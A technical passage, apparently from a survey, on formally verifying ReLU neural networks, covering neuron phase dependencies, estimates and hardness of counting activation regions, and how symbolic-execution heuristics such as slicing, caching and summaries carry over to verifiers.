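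Venus passes what it finds to a solver for mixed-integer programs, where each unstable neuron has an unknown δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The implication "if a is inactive, c is inactive" becomes the linear inequality δ_c ≤ δ_a. Venus repeats the analysis during the search, each time in four steps:

1. Take the phases that the solver has fixed so far.
2. Recalculate the bounds of the other neurons under those phases.
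3. Search for implications within each layer and between neighbouring layers.
4. Add them to the program as inequalities.

An implication found in step 3 may hold only under the phases from step 1, so its inequality needs extra terms. For example, if the solver had fixed another neuron d as inactive, Venus would add δ_c ≤ δ_a + δ_d, which has no effect when d is active.

Interval bounds treat the outputs of a layer as if they varied independently, so the method can miss dependencies. One of its lemmas states that an active neuron never determines the phase of a neuron in the next layer. This is true of the bounds, because the output of b ranges from 0 to the same maximum whether or not we know that b is active, but it is not true of the network itself. Suppose we restrict x in the running example to values from −1 to 1.2. If b is active, then x > 1, so the pre-activation of c is 1.5 − x,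 which is at least 0.3, and c must be active.

Another lemma states that dependencies over longer distances follow from those between neighbouring layers, and this too can fail. Let p = ReLU(x₁) and r = ReLU(x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let s = ReLU(4p + r − 0.5) and t = ReLU(s − 1) in the next two layers. If p is inactive, s is at most 0.5, so t is inactive, yet s can still take either phase. A verifier that misses an implication because of these gaps spends time on some impossible combinations, but it does not reach a wrong verdict.

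### What the dependencies save

Botoeva and colleagues tested Venus on a network that classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. For each of 100 images, they checked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.05 could alter the classification, with a time limit of one hour per image. The averages below cover only the images that every variant solved.

| Variant | Images solved | Average time (s) | Total time (s) |
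|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixed-integer program | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| With dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.1 | 8,561 |
| With dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.0 | 10,427 |
| With both kinds | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| With a tighter encoding of each ReLU instead | 100 | 36.0 | 6,778 |
| All methods together | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

Using both kinds of dependency cut the average time by about a third but solved no more images than the plain program. The tighter encoding helped less on average but more on the hardest cases. On these images, Venus as a whole was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier tool based on mixed-integer programming and 21 times as fast as the verifier Neurify, but its other techniques contributed to those speedups. Botoeva and colleagues switched off the dependency analysis for the collision avoidance networks, so the good results there are evidence for splitting the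 input range, not for using dependencies.

The analysis itself takes time proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width. On the digit network, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis at only one in about 4,000 to 7,000 of the points where the solver allowed it.

The successor tool, Venus2, uses dependencies to choose which neuron to split. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, build a graph with two nodes for each unstable neuron, one per phase, and an arrow wherever one phase forces another. Following the arrows from a phase leads to every phase it forces, directly or indirectly. Venus2 splits on the neuron whose two phases together force the most other phases. In the running example that neuron is a, because making it inactive also fixes the phases of b and c, and one half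 of the problem is then finished. If a phase forces some neuron to be both active and inactive, no input can produce that phase, and Venus2 discards that half.

Venus2 solved all 336 problems from the first verification competition within 30 minutes each, while Venus solved 275. Part of this gain came from running subproblems in parallel, but a comparison with random splitting isolates the effect of using dependencies to choose which neurons to split. For a network with six layers of 256 neurons and a pixel change of 0.05, Venus2 solved all 25 problems when it used dependencies and 18 when it split at random. On a two-layer network, it solved every problem either way, averaging 2.8 seconds with dependencies and 4.3 seconds with random splitting.

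More recent methods find dependencies by experiment. They temporarily fix a neuron in one phase, recalculate the bounds, and check which other neurons have become stable. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that if another neuron has the same phase in both halves of a trial split, it has that phase everywhere, with or without the split, because every input belongs to one of the halves.

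Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, run such trials on both phases of every unstable neuron before the search begins. They collect the results in an implication graph and pass it to a propositional logic solver, which can combine implications into longer chains. At each later subproblem, the solver checks whether the phases fixed so far contradict the graph. If they do, the verifier drops the subproblem without computing any bounds. The verifier repeats the trials when the search establishes more phases that hold for the whole problem.

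Adding this to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, raised the number of properties proved from 102 to 137 on digit networks and from 99 to 124 on the collision avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN gained less, with one to four more proofs on each of four sets of image classifiers, where it had proved 88 to 131 properties without it. The implications themselves rarely settled a subproblem, as the check against the graph succeeded about 1 percent of the time in Marabou and 2 to 7 percent of the time in α,β-CROWN. The trials also tighten the bounds of many neurons and help to shorten learned conflict clauses, but Davis and Wu do not report how much each part contributes to the number of proofs.

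### Convolutional layers and the choice of inputs

In a convolutional layer, which is common in image classifiers, each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. Two first-layer neurons whose windows do not overlap share no pixels, so if the allowed set lets every pixel vary independently, as local robustness usually does, the phase of one does not constrain the phase of the other. A 32 × 32 image has room for 100 non-overlapping 3 × 3 windows. If one neuron at each of these windows is unstable, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of their phases occur, as in the program that counts zeros.

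The windows widen with depth. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many earlier neurons can influence a given one. Going back through a layer turns a window of width w into one of width (w − 1)s + f, where f is the filter width and s is the stride, the distance between neighbouring windows. With filters of width 3 and a stride of 1, the width in pixels is 3 after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, so a neuron cannot depend on the full width of a 32-pixel image until the sixteenth layer. With a stride of 2, the widths are 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, so five layers are enough. Early convolutional layers are therefore the most promising place for techniques that rely on independent groups of neurons and the least promising for those that rely on strong dependencies.

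Dependencies also vary with the set of inputs. In the running example, b and c are unconnected when x ranges from −1 to 3. When x ranges from 0.6 to 3, an inactive b forces c to be active, and when x ranges from 1.1 to 1.4, all three neurons are stable and only the pattern 111 remains. Shrinking the input set can create dependencies but never invalidates existing ones. Venus therefore repeats its analysis during the search. At the start most neurons are unstable, and Botoeva and colleagues note that one neuron rarely changes the state of another at that stage.

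Because these implications depend on the input set, a verifier can reuse them only in some cases. If it derived an implication from the network and the input set alone, it can reuse that implication when checking another property over the same inputs or a subset of them. For a larger pixel change or a different image, it has to prove the implication again. A claim about how strongly a network's neurons are correlated is therefore incomplete without the input set, and two papers that report different degrees of correlation for the same network may both be right if they used different input sets.

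## Estimating how many patterns can occur

Some techniques process feasible paths one at a time, so anyone applying them to a network should first estimate how many it has. This number can differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude between two networks with the same number of neurons. It depends largely on n, the number of inputs that vary independently, and on how many neurons are unstable. Stable neurons add no patterns, so the estimates below can leave them out.

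### One hidden layer

In a layer of ten neurons with two inputs, the boundary between each neuron's two phases is a line in the plane. If no two of these lines are parallel and no three meet at one point, the kth line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines at different points, which divide it into k pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the kth line adds k regions. Ten lines therefore divide the plane into 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, so only 56 of the 1,024 candidate patterns are feasible.

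The argument works in any dimension. The mth hyperplane adds one region for each piece into which the earlier hyperplanes divide it, and the number of pieces is the region count for m − 1 hyperplanes in n − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step down to a single hyperplane leads to a classical formula, which Hanin and Rolnick use as their starting point. For m neurons and n inputs, the number of regions is

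C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. The hyperplanes must be in general position, which means that they have no special alignments such as parallel hyperplanes or more than n of them meeting at a point. Randomly chosen weights satisfy this with probability 1.

If m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!. For 300 neurons and 5 inputs, the sum is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidate patterns. The next table shows how the count for a layer of 100 neurons depends on the number of inputs.

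| Inputs that vary | Feasible patterns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 50 | 6.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Once n reaches m, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ, so every candidate is feasible. This is because m linear equations in at least m unknowns normally have a solution, so for any choice of pre-activation values, some input produces them all.

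The formula rules out exactly half of the candidate patterns when m = 2n + 1. A layer that takes 784-pixel images as input would need 1,569 neurons to reach even half, so the formula does not help with inputs of this size.

It also counts patterns over the whole input space, whereas a robustness query allows only a small box around one image. Many boundaries miss the box, and others pass through it but cross each other outside it. If U neurons are unstable in the box, at most 2ᵁ patterns are feasible. Normally at least U + 1 are feasible, because each boundary that enters the box splits at least one region. With ten unstable neurons, there are at most 1,024 patterns however many pixels vary, but with 200, the range between the two bounds is too wide to be useful.

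### The most a deep network can have

With one input, a single layer of three neurons gives at most four patterns. The running example has five because the boundary of c consists of two points instead of one. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows the same effect with two inputs. Three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a fourth neuron, in the second layer, bends into a closed ring that passes through six of them, which brings the total to 13, whereas four neurons in a single layer would give at most 11.

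Depth can multiply this effect. Consider two neurons that compute

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. A second copy that takes t(x) as its input folds the interval again, which gives a function with four linear pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and give 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input gives at most 21.

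Guido Montúfar and colleagues published a general construction of this kind in 2014, and *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) writes out its weights explicitly. Each layer divides its neurons equally among the n inputs. With p neurons per input, a layer can fold each input's range into p pieces, so h layers produce p to the power nh linear regions. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) points out that the number of regions therefore grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. For a network with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the construction gives at least 10³⁰ regions.

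A network needs precisely chosen weights to reach the maximum number of patterns. Patel and Montúfar (2024) write in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that such weights typically make up only a small part of all possible weights. The maximum is therefore a poor estimate of how many patterns occur in a trained network.

### The average for random weights

Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem bounds the average number of activation regions in a network with random weights and biases. It assumes the following:

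- No two connections share a weight. This excludes convolutional layers, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.
- The weights and biases have continuous distributions, and each bias stays random even when all the other parameters are known.
- The slope of each pre-activation, as a function of the network's input, stays bounded on average at every input.
- The probability density of the biases is bounded, so they do not cluster tightly around particular values.

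Let N be the total number of neurons, and suppose it is at least n. Then for any sufficiently large cube of inputs, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ⁿ / n!

where T is a constant that depends on the bounds for the slopes and the bias density. The number of layers does not appear. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ.

A network with a single input x shows why a bound like this holds. If a neuron's pre-activation is s(x) + b, where b is its bias, the neuron changes phase wherever the graph of s crosses the level −b. To cross that level many times, the graph must oscillate around it, which requires steep slopes unless the oscillations are small. Small oscillations cross the level only if b falls within a narrow range, which is unlikely for a random bias. The expected number of crossings between two points is at most the largest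 value of the bias density times the integral of |s′(x)| between those points. Each neuron therefore contributes a limited number of boundary points per unit of length, whichever layer it is in. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a simplified version in which only the biases are random.

The folding network escapes this limit because its slopes double with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten. Its second neuron also needs a bias that places the fold exactly in the middle.

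In a network with n inputs and N neurons, the corners of the regions are points where n boundaries meet. There are about Nⁿ/n! ways to choose n of the neurons. If each choice produces a limited number of corners per unit of volume, the number of regions grows at the same rate as the number of choices.

People often quote the result as Nⁿ/n!, without the constant T. This is Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for the total over the whole input space, based on a heuristic argument. With the usual scaling of random weights, the slopes have the same covariance in every layer, so each neuron should add about as many regions as it would in a single layer. The theorem is weaker because its bound includes a factor of Tⁿ. With five inputs, T = 10 would raise the bound by a factor of 100,000. The theorem also does not cover very small cubes, such as those in many robustness queries.

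### What happens in training

The theorem also covers trained networks if the slopes and the bias density stay bounded, but nothing guarantees that they do. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions during training. They added the neurons one at a time and checked which existing regions each new boundary cut. A boundary cuts a region if the neuron's pre-activation is positive at some of the region's corners and negative at others. They did this only on lines and planes because the number of regions grows so quickly with dimension.

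In networks that classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the number of regions on a plane through the origin and two random training images was close to N²/2 before training. For three layers of 20 neurons (N = 60), this is 1,800 regions, out of about 10¹⁸ candidate patterns. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count fell slightly and then recovered, but never grew exponentially.

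They then tried tasks where more regions should help. In one, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to learn digits after some labels had been replaced with random ones. Along lines through the origin and a digit image, the expected number of regions was about 96, one per neuron. Randomizing more labels increased the number of regions, but only by a small constant factor. Another network of the same size had to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The plane was the network's entire input space, and the estimate was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Again the count rose only moderately, and changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights made little difference.

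These experiments are good evidence against exponential growth with depth. But for the digit networks, they can't be used to estimate the total count, because they cover only a two-dimensional plane in a 784-dimensional input space. With 60 neurons and 784 inputs, the theorem's bound is the trivial 2⁶⁰ per unit of volume.

Later work has confirmed the estimate most precisely for networks with one input variable. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves that as the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the expected number of points where the slope changes approaches the number of neurons, regardless of depth.

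That result covers the whole real line. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) shows that depth can even reduce the count on a bounded interval. For one choice of weight scale, its formula predicts 97 intervals between −1 and 1 when 192 neurons are in one layer, about 86 when they are split into layers of 128 and 64, and about 69 when they are split into three layers of 64. Simulations of the two deeper networks agreed with these predictions to within half an interval. With two or more inputs, the paper's methods can predict the total size of the boundaries, but this does not determine the number of regions.

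Training also moves the boundaries. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to distinguish benign from malignant tumours using 30 measurements, and counted phase changes along straight lines between cases. Training reduced the count by 24 percent between two malignant cases and by 23 percent between two benign ones, but raised it by 19 percent between a benign and a malignant case. Each count changed in the same direction in all 50 runs.

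Patel and Montúfar describe related experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped late in training while the networks became more robust. A small box around a typical image may therefore contain fewer patterns than estimated for random weights, and a set that crosses from one class to another may contain more.

### Measured counts for ACAS Xu

The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified come from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers compressed a two-gigabyte lookup table into 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Because there are so few inputs, one can count the paths for some queries exactly.

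*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) enumerates feasible paths with a method that closely resembles symbolic execution. The method passes the set of allowed inputs through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set wherever symbolic execution would fork, so each set that reaches the output corresponds to one feasible path.

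Property 9 on network 3-3 had 338,600 paths, and an older tool that uses the same basic method reported the same number. Property 2 on network 4-2 had 484,555 paths. Property 7 allows the entire input space, and the tool explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a counterexample and stopped, so the full count is unknown.

The estimate Nⁿ/n! for these networks is about 2 × 10¹⁰. The count for property 9 is about 60,000 times smaller, which is plausible because the property restricts the inputs to a small part of the space. The search for property 7 ended early, so its result is compatible with the estimate but does not test it. A program with 18 or 19 independent if-statements would have about as many paths as the 300 neurons have activation patterns for property 9.

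### Why exact counting is no shortcut

An exact count would be better than an estimate, but the known methods for finding one take a lot of computation. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each solution quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

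This is consistent with the simple formula for one layer, which requires general position. For example, a layer might have three inputs x, y and z, and three neurons with the pre-activations x − y, y − z and x − z. The formula gives eight patterns, but only six can occur, one for each order of the three inputs. If the first two neurons are active, then x > y > z, so the third must be active as well. If the first two are inactive, so is the third.

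One can build a similar network from any graph, with one input per node and one neuron per edge. A pattern then gives every edge a direction, from the larger input to the smaller, and the feasible patterns are those without a directed cycle. Counting the ways to direct a graph's edges without creating a cycle is #P-hard.

Training hardly ever produces weights that align so exactly, so the formula normally gives the exact count for a trained layer over the whole input space. Over a restricted set of inputs, it gives only an upper limit, because some of the crossings may lie outside that set.

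Stargalla and colleagues also show that approximate counting is hard for deeper networks, though they count linear regions of the function rather than activation patterns. They build a network with three hidden layers from a logical formula with n variables. If no assignment of values makes the formula true, the network outputs zero everywhere and so has a single linear region. Otherwise it has at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions. Even a very rough approximation of the count would distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers.

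The network has many activation patterns in both cases, so the argument does not show that approximating their number is hard. For networks with one hidden layer, it is an open problem under every definition of a region whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number well.

Many exact counting methods start in one region and move to its neighbours until they have visited every region. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, no matter how many neurons there are, so each step can be manageable. Once a method has reached a region, checking the property there takes only one or a few linear programs, so counting this way takes about as much computation as verifying the network by enumeration. Verification may take less, because it can stop at the first counterexample.

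### Activation regions and linear regions

Published counts also differ because authors count different things. A linear region is, roughly, a part of the input space on which the network computes one affine function. Two neighbouring activation regions can have the same affine function, in which case they form a single linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature. The next table gives the count under each definition for the running example and for their network with two inputs and six ReLUs.

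| What one counts | Running example | Two-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns, including those that occur only on a boundary | 5 | 7 |
| Activation regions of full dimension | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest convex pieces that fit together face to face, each with one affine function | 4 | 4 |
| Largest open connected sets with one affine function | 4 | 3 |
| Largest closed connected sets with one affine function | 4 | 3 |
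| Different affine functions | 3 | 3 |

In the running example, the patterns 000 and 100 both give the output 0 and lie next to each other, so they form one linear region. The pattern 110 also gives 0 but lies elsewhere, so it is a separate region under every definition except the last.

Path enumeration visits every feasible activation pattern, so the first row is the relevant one. The second is usually close enough, because patterns that occur only on a boundary are rare. The last four rows can be far too low. For example, if every neuron in some layer is inactive over a large part of the input space, the output is constant there, and many activation regions merge into one linear region.

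With wide layers, the difference is usually small. Özkan and Hirsch took 159,100 measurements along lines through their tumour networks. The number of phase changes in the neurons matched the number of slope changes in the output in all but six cases, which they attribute to limited numerical precision. The definition used is worth checking when layers are narrow or when a bound comes from a paper on how complicated a function a network can represent.

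### Making an estimate

For a particular verification problem, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the number n of quantities that vary independently. If the query only brightens an image by adding the same amount to every pixel, then n is 1, even though all 784 inputs change.
2. Calculate bounds on the pre-activations over the allowed inputs, and count the neurons U that may be unstable.
3. Put U and n into the sum of binomial coefficients. For one hidden layer, this gives an upper limit, and for a deep network it gives a rough guess.
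4. For a deep network, check the guess by sampling.

The simplest sampling method is to run the network on random allowed inputs and count the distinct patterns. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this as a way to get a lower bound. Repeated patterns also help estimate the total. If 10,000 random inputs include 50 pairs with the same pattern, then about one pair in a million matches, which suggests that there are at least a million patterns. The true number can be much higher, because random inputs rarely fall into small regions.

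Donald Knuth's 1975 method for search trees avoids this bias. It follows one path through the network program and, at each neuron, uses linear programs to find out which phases are still possible. If both are, it chooses one by tossing a coin. A path with k coin tosses gives the estimate 2ᵏ, and the average of these estimates over many paths approaches the true count.

In the running example, the first toss decides the phase of a. If a is inactive, there are no more tosses and the estimate is 2. If a is active, b and c each need a toss, and the estimate is 8. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 5, the correct number of patterns. In larger networks, individual estimates can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the average of a few may be misleading.

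The most common error is to quote 2ᴺ as the amount of work. For ACAS Xu, 2ᴺ is about 10⁸⁵ times the number of patterns counted for property 9, almost entirely because the networks have only five inputs. Exploring only a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations is weak evidence for a method, since plain path enumeration does so too. A fair comparison uses the number of feasible patterns or the number of cases an existing verifier had to examine.

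The opposite error is to apply a count from a line, a plane or a five-input network to images. Hanin and Rolnick's 1,800 regions in a plane, for example, are only a lower bound on the number of feasible patterns a digit classifier has over a larger input set that contains the plane.

Bak and colleagues also tried path enumeration on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It worked when the allowed changes were small enough, but they concluded that it was the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths quickly grows too large to enumerate.

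## Slicing, splitting constraints and reusing summaries

Symbolic execution can often handle programs with far too many paths to enumerate, partly because different parts of a program tend to depend little on each other. Slicing, constraint independence, query caching and function summaries all exploit this. A fully connected network has almost none of the separation these techniques need, although stable neurons, convolutional layers and repeated queries restore some of it.

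### The four heuristics on a small program

The following program takes a temperature t and the weights u and v of two parcels, and returns the total postage:

```
function fee(w):
    if w > 20:  return 9
    else:       return 4

if t > 30:  warning = 1
else:       warning = 0
total = fee(u) + fee(v)
return total
```

Its three tests concern different unknowns, so all eight paths are feasible. Suppose we want to check that the total never exceeds 15.

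Slicing removes every statement that cannot affect the result in question. The variable `warning` does not affect the total, so the slice omits the test on t, leaving four paths.

Constraint independence divides a path condition into groups that share no unknowns. The condition t > 30, u > 20, v ≤ 20 has three such groups, so a query about v needs only the constraint on v. This makes each query smaller but leaves the number of paths unchanged. Path partitioning, a related technique that Baldoni and colleagues describe, does reduce the number of paths. It explores one group of inputs at a time and holds the others at fixed values, so 30 independent tests need at most 60 runs instead of a billion. It works only if no statement is affected by inputs from more than one group.

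Query caching stores the solver's answers. KLEE can use a stored answer even when the new set of constraints is not identical:

- If a subset of the new constraints has no solution, neither does the whole set.
- A solution to a larger set also solves the new one.
- A solution to a smaller set may solve the new one, and checking it takes little time.

Caching works well with independence. The program above reaches the test on v with four different combinations of outcomes for t and u, but all four queries are the same once they are reduced to the constraints on v. On a collection of standard Unix utilities, the two techniques together cut KLEE's solver queries to about 5 percent of the original number and its average running time from 300 seconds to 20.

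A function summary gives the input condition and the result for each path through a function. The summary of `fee` is "w > 20 and the result is 9, or w ≤ 20 and the result is 4". The tool derives it once and uses it at both calls. This saves work if the program calls the function often and the function has few paths.

### Slicing

The collision avoidance networks have six layers of 50 ReLUs, and each neuron receives every output of the layer before it. A slice that starts from a neuron in the sixth layer therefore contains all 250 neurons of the earlier layers and all five inputs. If the property concerns only one output, slicing can discard the other outputs but none of the 300 ReLUs. A slicer that tracks only which values feed into which cannot drop a connection unless its weight is exactly zero, and training rarely produces such weights.

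Slicing becomes useful when it takes the allowed inputs into account. A tool can then delete neurons that are inactive for all those inputs and merge neurons that are always active into the surrounding linear operations. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) does this while keeping the network in ordinary layers, so existing verifiers still work on it.

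Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five ReLUs and two outputs. Bounds on the pre-activations show that one ReLU is always inactive and three are always active. The method deletes the inactive one and replaces the three active ones with two neurons that compute their combined contributions to the outputs, x₁ − x₂ + 1 for the first and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 for the second. The first sum can fall to −1, which a ReLU would set to 0, so the method adds 1 to that neuron's bias and subtracts it again at the output. The reduced network has three ReLUs and gives the same outputs on the allowed inputs.

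In general, a layer's always-active neurons can be replaced by at most as many neurons as the next layer has. The method therefore starts from the output end, where layers are small. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmarks, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average and 95 times fewer in the best case. α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times as fast on average. The verifier VeriNet ran up to 1.6 times as fast and proved 25.9 percent more properties.

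These speedups are much smaller than the reduction in size, probably because symbolic execution and branch and bound never need to split on a stable neuron. Deleting stable neurons makes each case faster to process but doesn't reduce the number of cases. Proving that more neurons are stable can help more, because *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that the worst-case search grows as 2ᵁ for U unstable neurons. Each additional neuron that is proved stable with tighter bounds therefore halves the worst case.

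Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard, so no tool can be expected to find all the stable neurons efficiently. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes finding every inactive neuron as almost equivalent to solving the original problem. The slice is also valid only for the inputs that the bounds covered. A tool that slices before the search must not use bounds that assume a particular split, because they leave out some of the allowed inputs. During the search, it can slice further. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that looks for neurons that are stable in the current subproblem, even if they are unstable over the whole input set.

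Some methods create stable neurons by changing the network. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) looks for neurons that have the same phase on, for example, at least 99 percent of sampled inputs. It shifts their biases until they are stable, removes those that are always inactive, and merges neurons that behave alike. This reduces the number of linear regions but changes the function the network computes. A property proved for the modified network may not hold for the original, so the proof is useful only if people deploy the modified network.

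### Splitting the path condition

For a collision avoidance network, a path condition consists of 300 inequalities over the same five inputs. Almost every inequality contains all five, so constraint independence yields a single group. The exceptions are inequalities with no unknowns, such as the test for c in the running example when a and b are both inactive, which a tool can settle without a solver. Path partitioning fails at the first neuron because its weighted sum combines every input.

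When Gopinath and colleagues built DeepCheck, they found that a path condition can strain a modern SMT solver (a solver that handles logical formulas containing arithmetic) even when only one input is unknown. Their network had 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons. They attribute the difficulty to parsing and simplifying constraints that are "conceptually rather simple but syntactically quite complex". A third-layer neuron's expression contains those of ten second-layer neurons, each of which contains those of ten first-layer neurons. By the fourth layer, an unsimplified expression can contain the same pixel 1,000 times, once for each route through the three earlier layers, although all these terms could be combined into one with a single coefficient.

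DeepCheck calculates that coefficient while it runs the network on the original image. Alongside each neuron's value, it keeps a list of how strongly the value depends on each pixel. It combines the lists of the previous layer with the same weights as the values, and sets the list to zero if the neuron is inactive. In the running example at x = 0.8, a has the coefficient 1 and b has 0, so c has 1 − 2·0 = 1. All pixels except the chosen one keep their concrete values and merge into a constant. Each ReLU then contributes one inequality of the form

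B + C·X > 0 or B + C·X ≤ 0,

where X is the unknown pixel and B and C are known numbers. Where C is zero, DeepCheck drops the inequality.

In this form, the problem hardly needs a solver. Each inequality gives an upper or lower limit for X, so it is enough to compare the largest lower limit with the smallest upper limit. The difficulty came from how the translated program wrote the constraints, so it is worth checking that a program analyser collects terms before running it on network code. Collecting terms still helps when all pixels are unknown, but each path then needs a linear program in 784 unknowns.

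Each DeepCheck query covers only one activation pattern, so a query without a solution does not prove that the network withstands changes to the chosen inputs. *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, a later paper on DeepCheck by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, overstates this result by describing it as such a proof.

### Caching solver answers

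A cache is useful only if constraints recur, as they do in the first layer. Suppose neurons 3 and 40 cannot both be active. A search that goes through the neurons in order reaches this contradiction again for many combinations of the phases of neurons 4 to 39, and each time it can look up the result in the cache.

In deeper layers, the inequality depends on the earlier phases, as the test for c depends on the phase of b, so an answer found under one phase cannot be reused under the other. In a wide network, changing a single first-layer phase normally changes every inequality from the second layer on. Putting constraints into a standard form, as the Green framework does to reuse answers between different programs, does not help because the coefficients themselves differ.

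A tool can still reuse contradictions from deeper layers if it stores the phases instead of the inequalities, since a full set of earlier phases determines the inequality. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses small contradictory sets of phases to skip other paths that contain them. Learned conflict clauses develop the same idea.

Reusing solutions works better. If the search already has an input that follows the current path prefix, running the network on it takes very little time and shows whether the next neuron is active or inactive. That side of the test is therefore feasible, and only the other side needs a solver query. For example, x = 0.8 satisfies the prefix "a active" and also makes b inactive and c active, so the tool can follow that whole path without a solver query. This avoids at least half of the feasibility queries, but it doesn't reduce the number of paths.

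### Summarising a layer

A summary of a layer, the obvious unit to treat as a function, would never be reused, because a feedforward program calls each layer once, with weights that no other layer has.

Computing an exact summary also takes a lot of computation, because it needs one case for each feasible combination of phases. For the first layer of a collision avoidance network, with 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula for hyperplanes in general position gives 2,369,936 cases. For the second layer, a summary that holds for any 50 incoming numbers needs up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Bak and colleagues counted only 338,600 paths through the entire network for property 9. Summarising a later layer in isolation adds cases that cannot occur, because it ignores that the layer's 50 incoming numbers all come from the same five inputs.

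A single ReLU is a better candidate for a summary, because the network calls it 300 times and it has only two cases. But its summary is just the usual solver encoding of a ReLU, which leaves the solver to choose between the two cases for each of the 300 calls.

Some properties do involve two calls to the whole network. Global robustness, for instance, requires that any two inputs at most ε apart give outputs at most δ apart. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, explain that existing tools copy the network for each input. Several then bound the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy.

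The running example shows why they don't summarise the network once and use the result twice. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1, a summary that gives only the output range, 0 to 0.5, allows the two outputs to differ by 0.5. An exact summary would require checking 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of patterns. Passing the difference through the layers is quick. Since a and b can each change by at most 0.1, the pre-activation of c changes by at most 0.1 + 2·0.1 = 0.3, and so does the output. This bound is loose, as the true maximum is 0.1. To tighten such bounds, Fukuda and colleagues split on the sign of a difference between two neurons instead of on one neuron's phase. On 817 problems, this solved more instances in less time than splitting on individual neurons.

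### Reusing a proof for many inputs

A verifier often has to check thousands of similar queries about one network, so it can reuse a summary across queries, much as a program analysis reuses a function's summary across calls. The summary can also be much simpler if it only has to prove the property. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are boxes of values at some layer k for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the correct class. For a new query, the verifier calculates bounds up to layer k. If they lie inside a template, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

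The saving depends on the hit rate ρ, the fraction of queries that fall inside a template. With L layers that each take the same time, a template at layer k saves a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the work. At layer 2 of 7, a hit rate of 60 percent saves 43 percent. At layer 5, even 90 percent saves only 26 percent. Let h be the average time per query for making and checking templates, as a fraction of one full verification. Reuse then pays if

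ρ > h · L/(L − k).

A template must be wide enough to contain many queries but narrow enough for the verifier to prove the rest. Any neuron that is unstable in one of the queries is also unstable in a template that contains it. If different queries make different neurons unstable, all those neurons are unstable in a shared template, and its bounds become too loose. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. Hit rates were usually low where this share was low. Early layers of some image networks also had few hits, even though many of their neurons were jointly stable, because the ranges of values still differed too much between queries.

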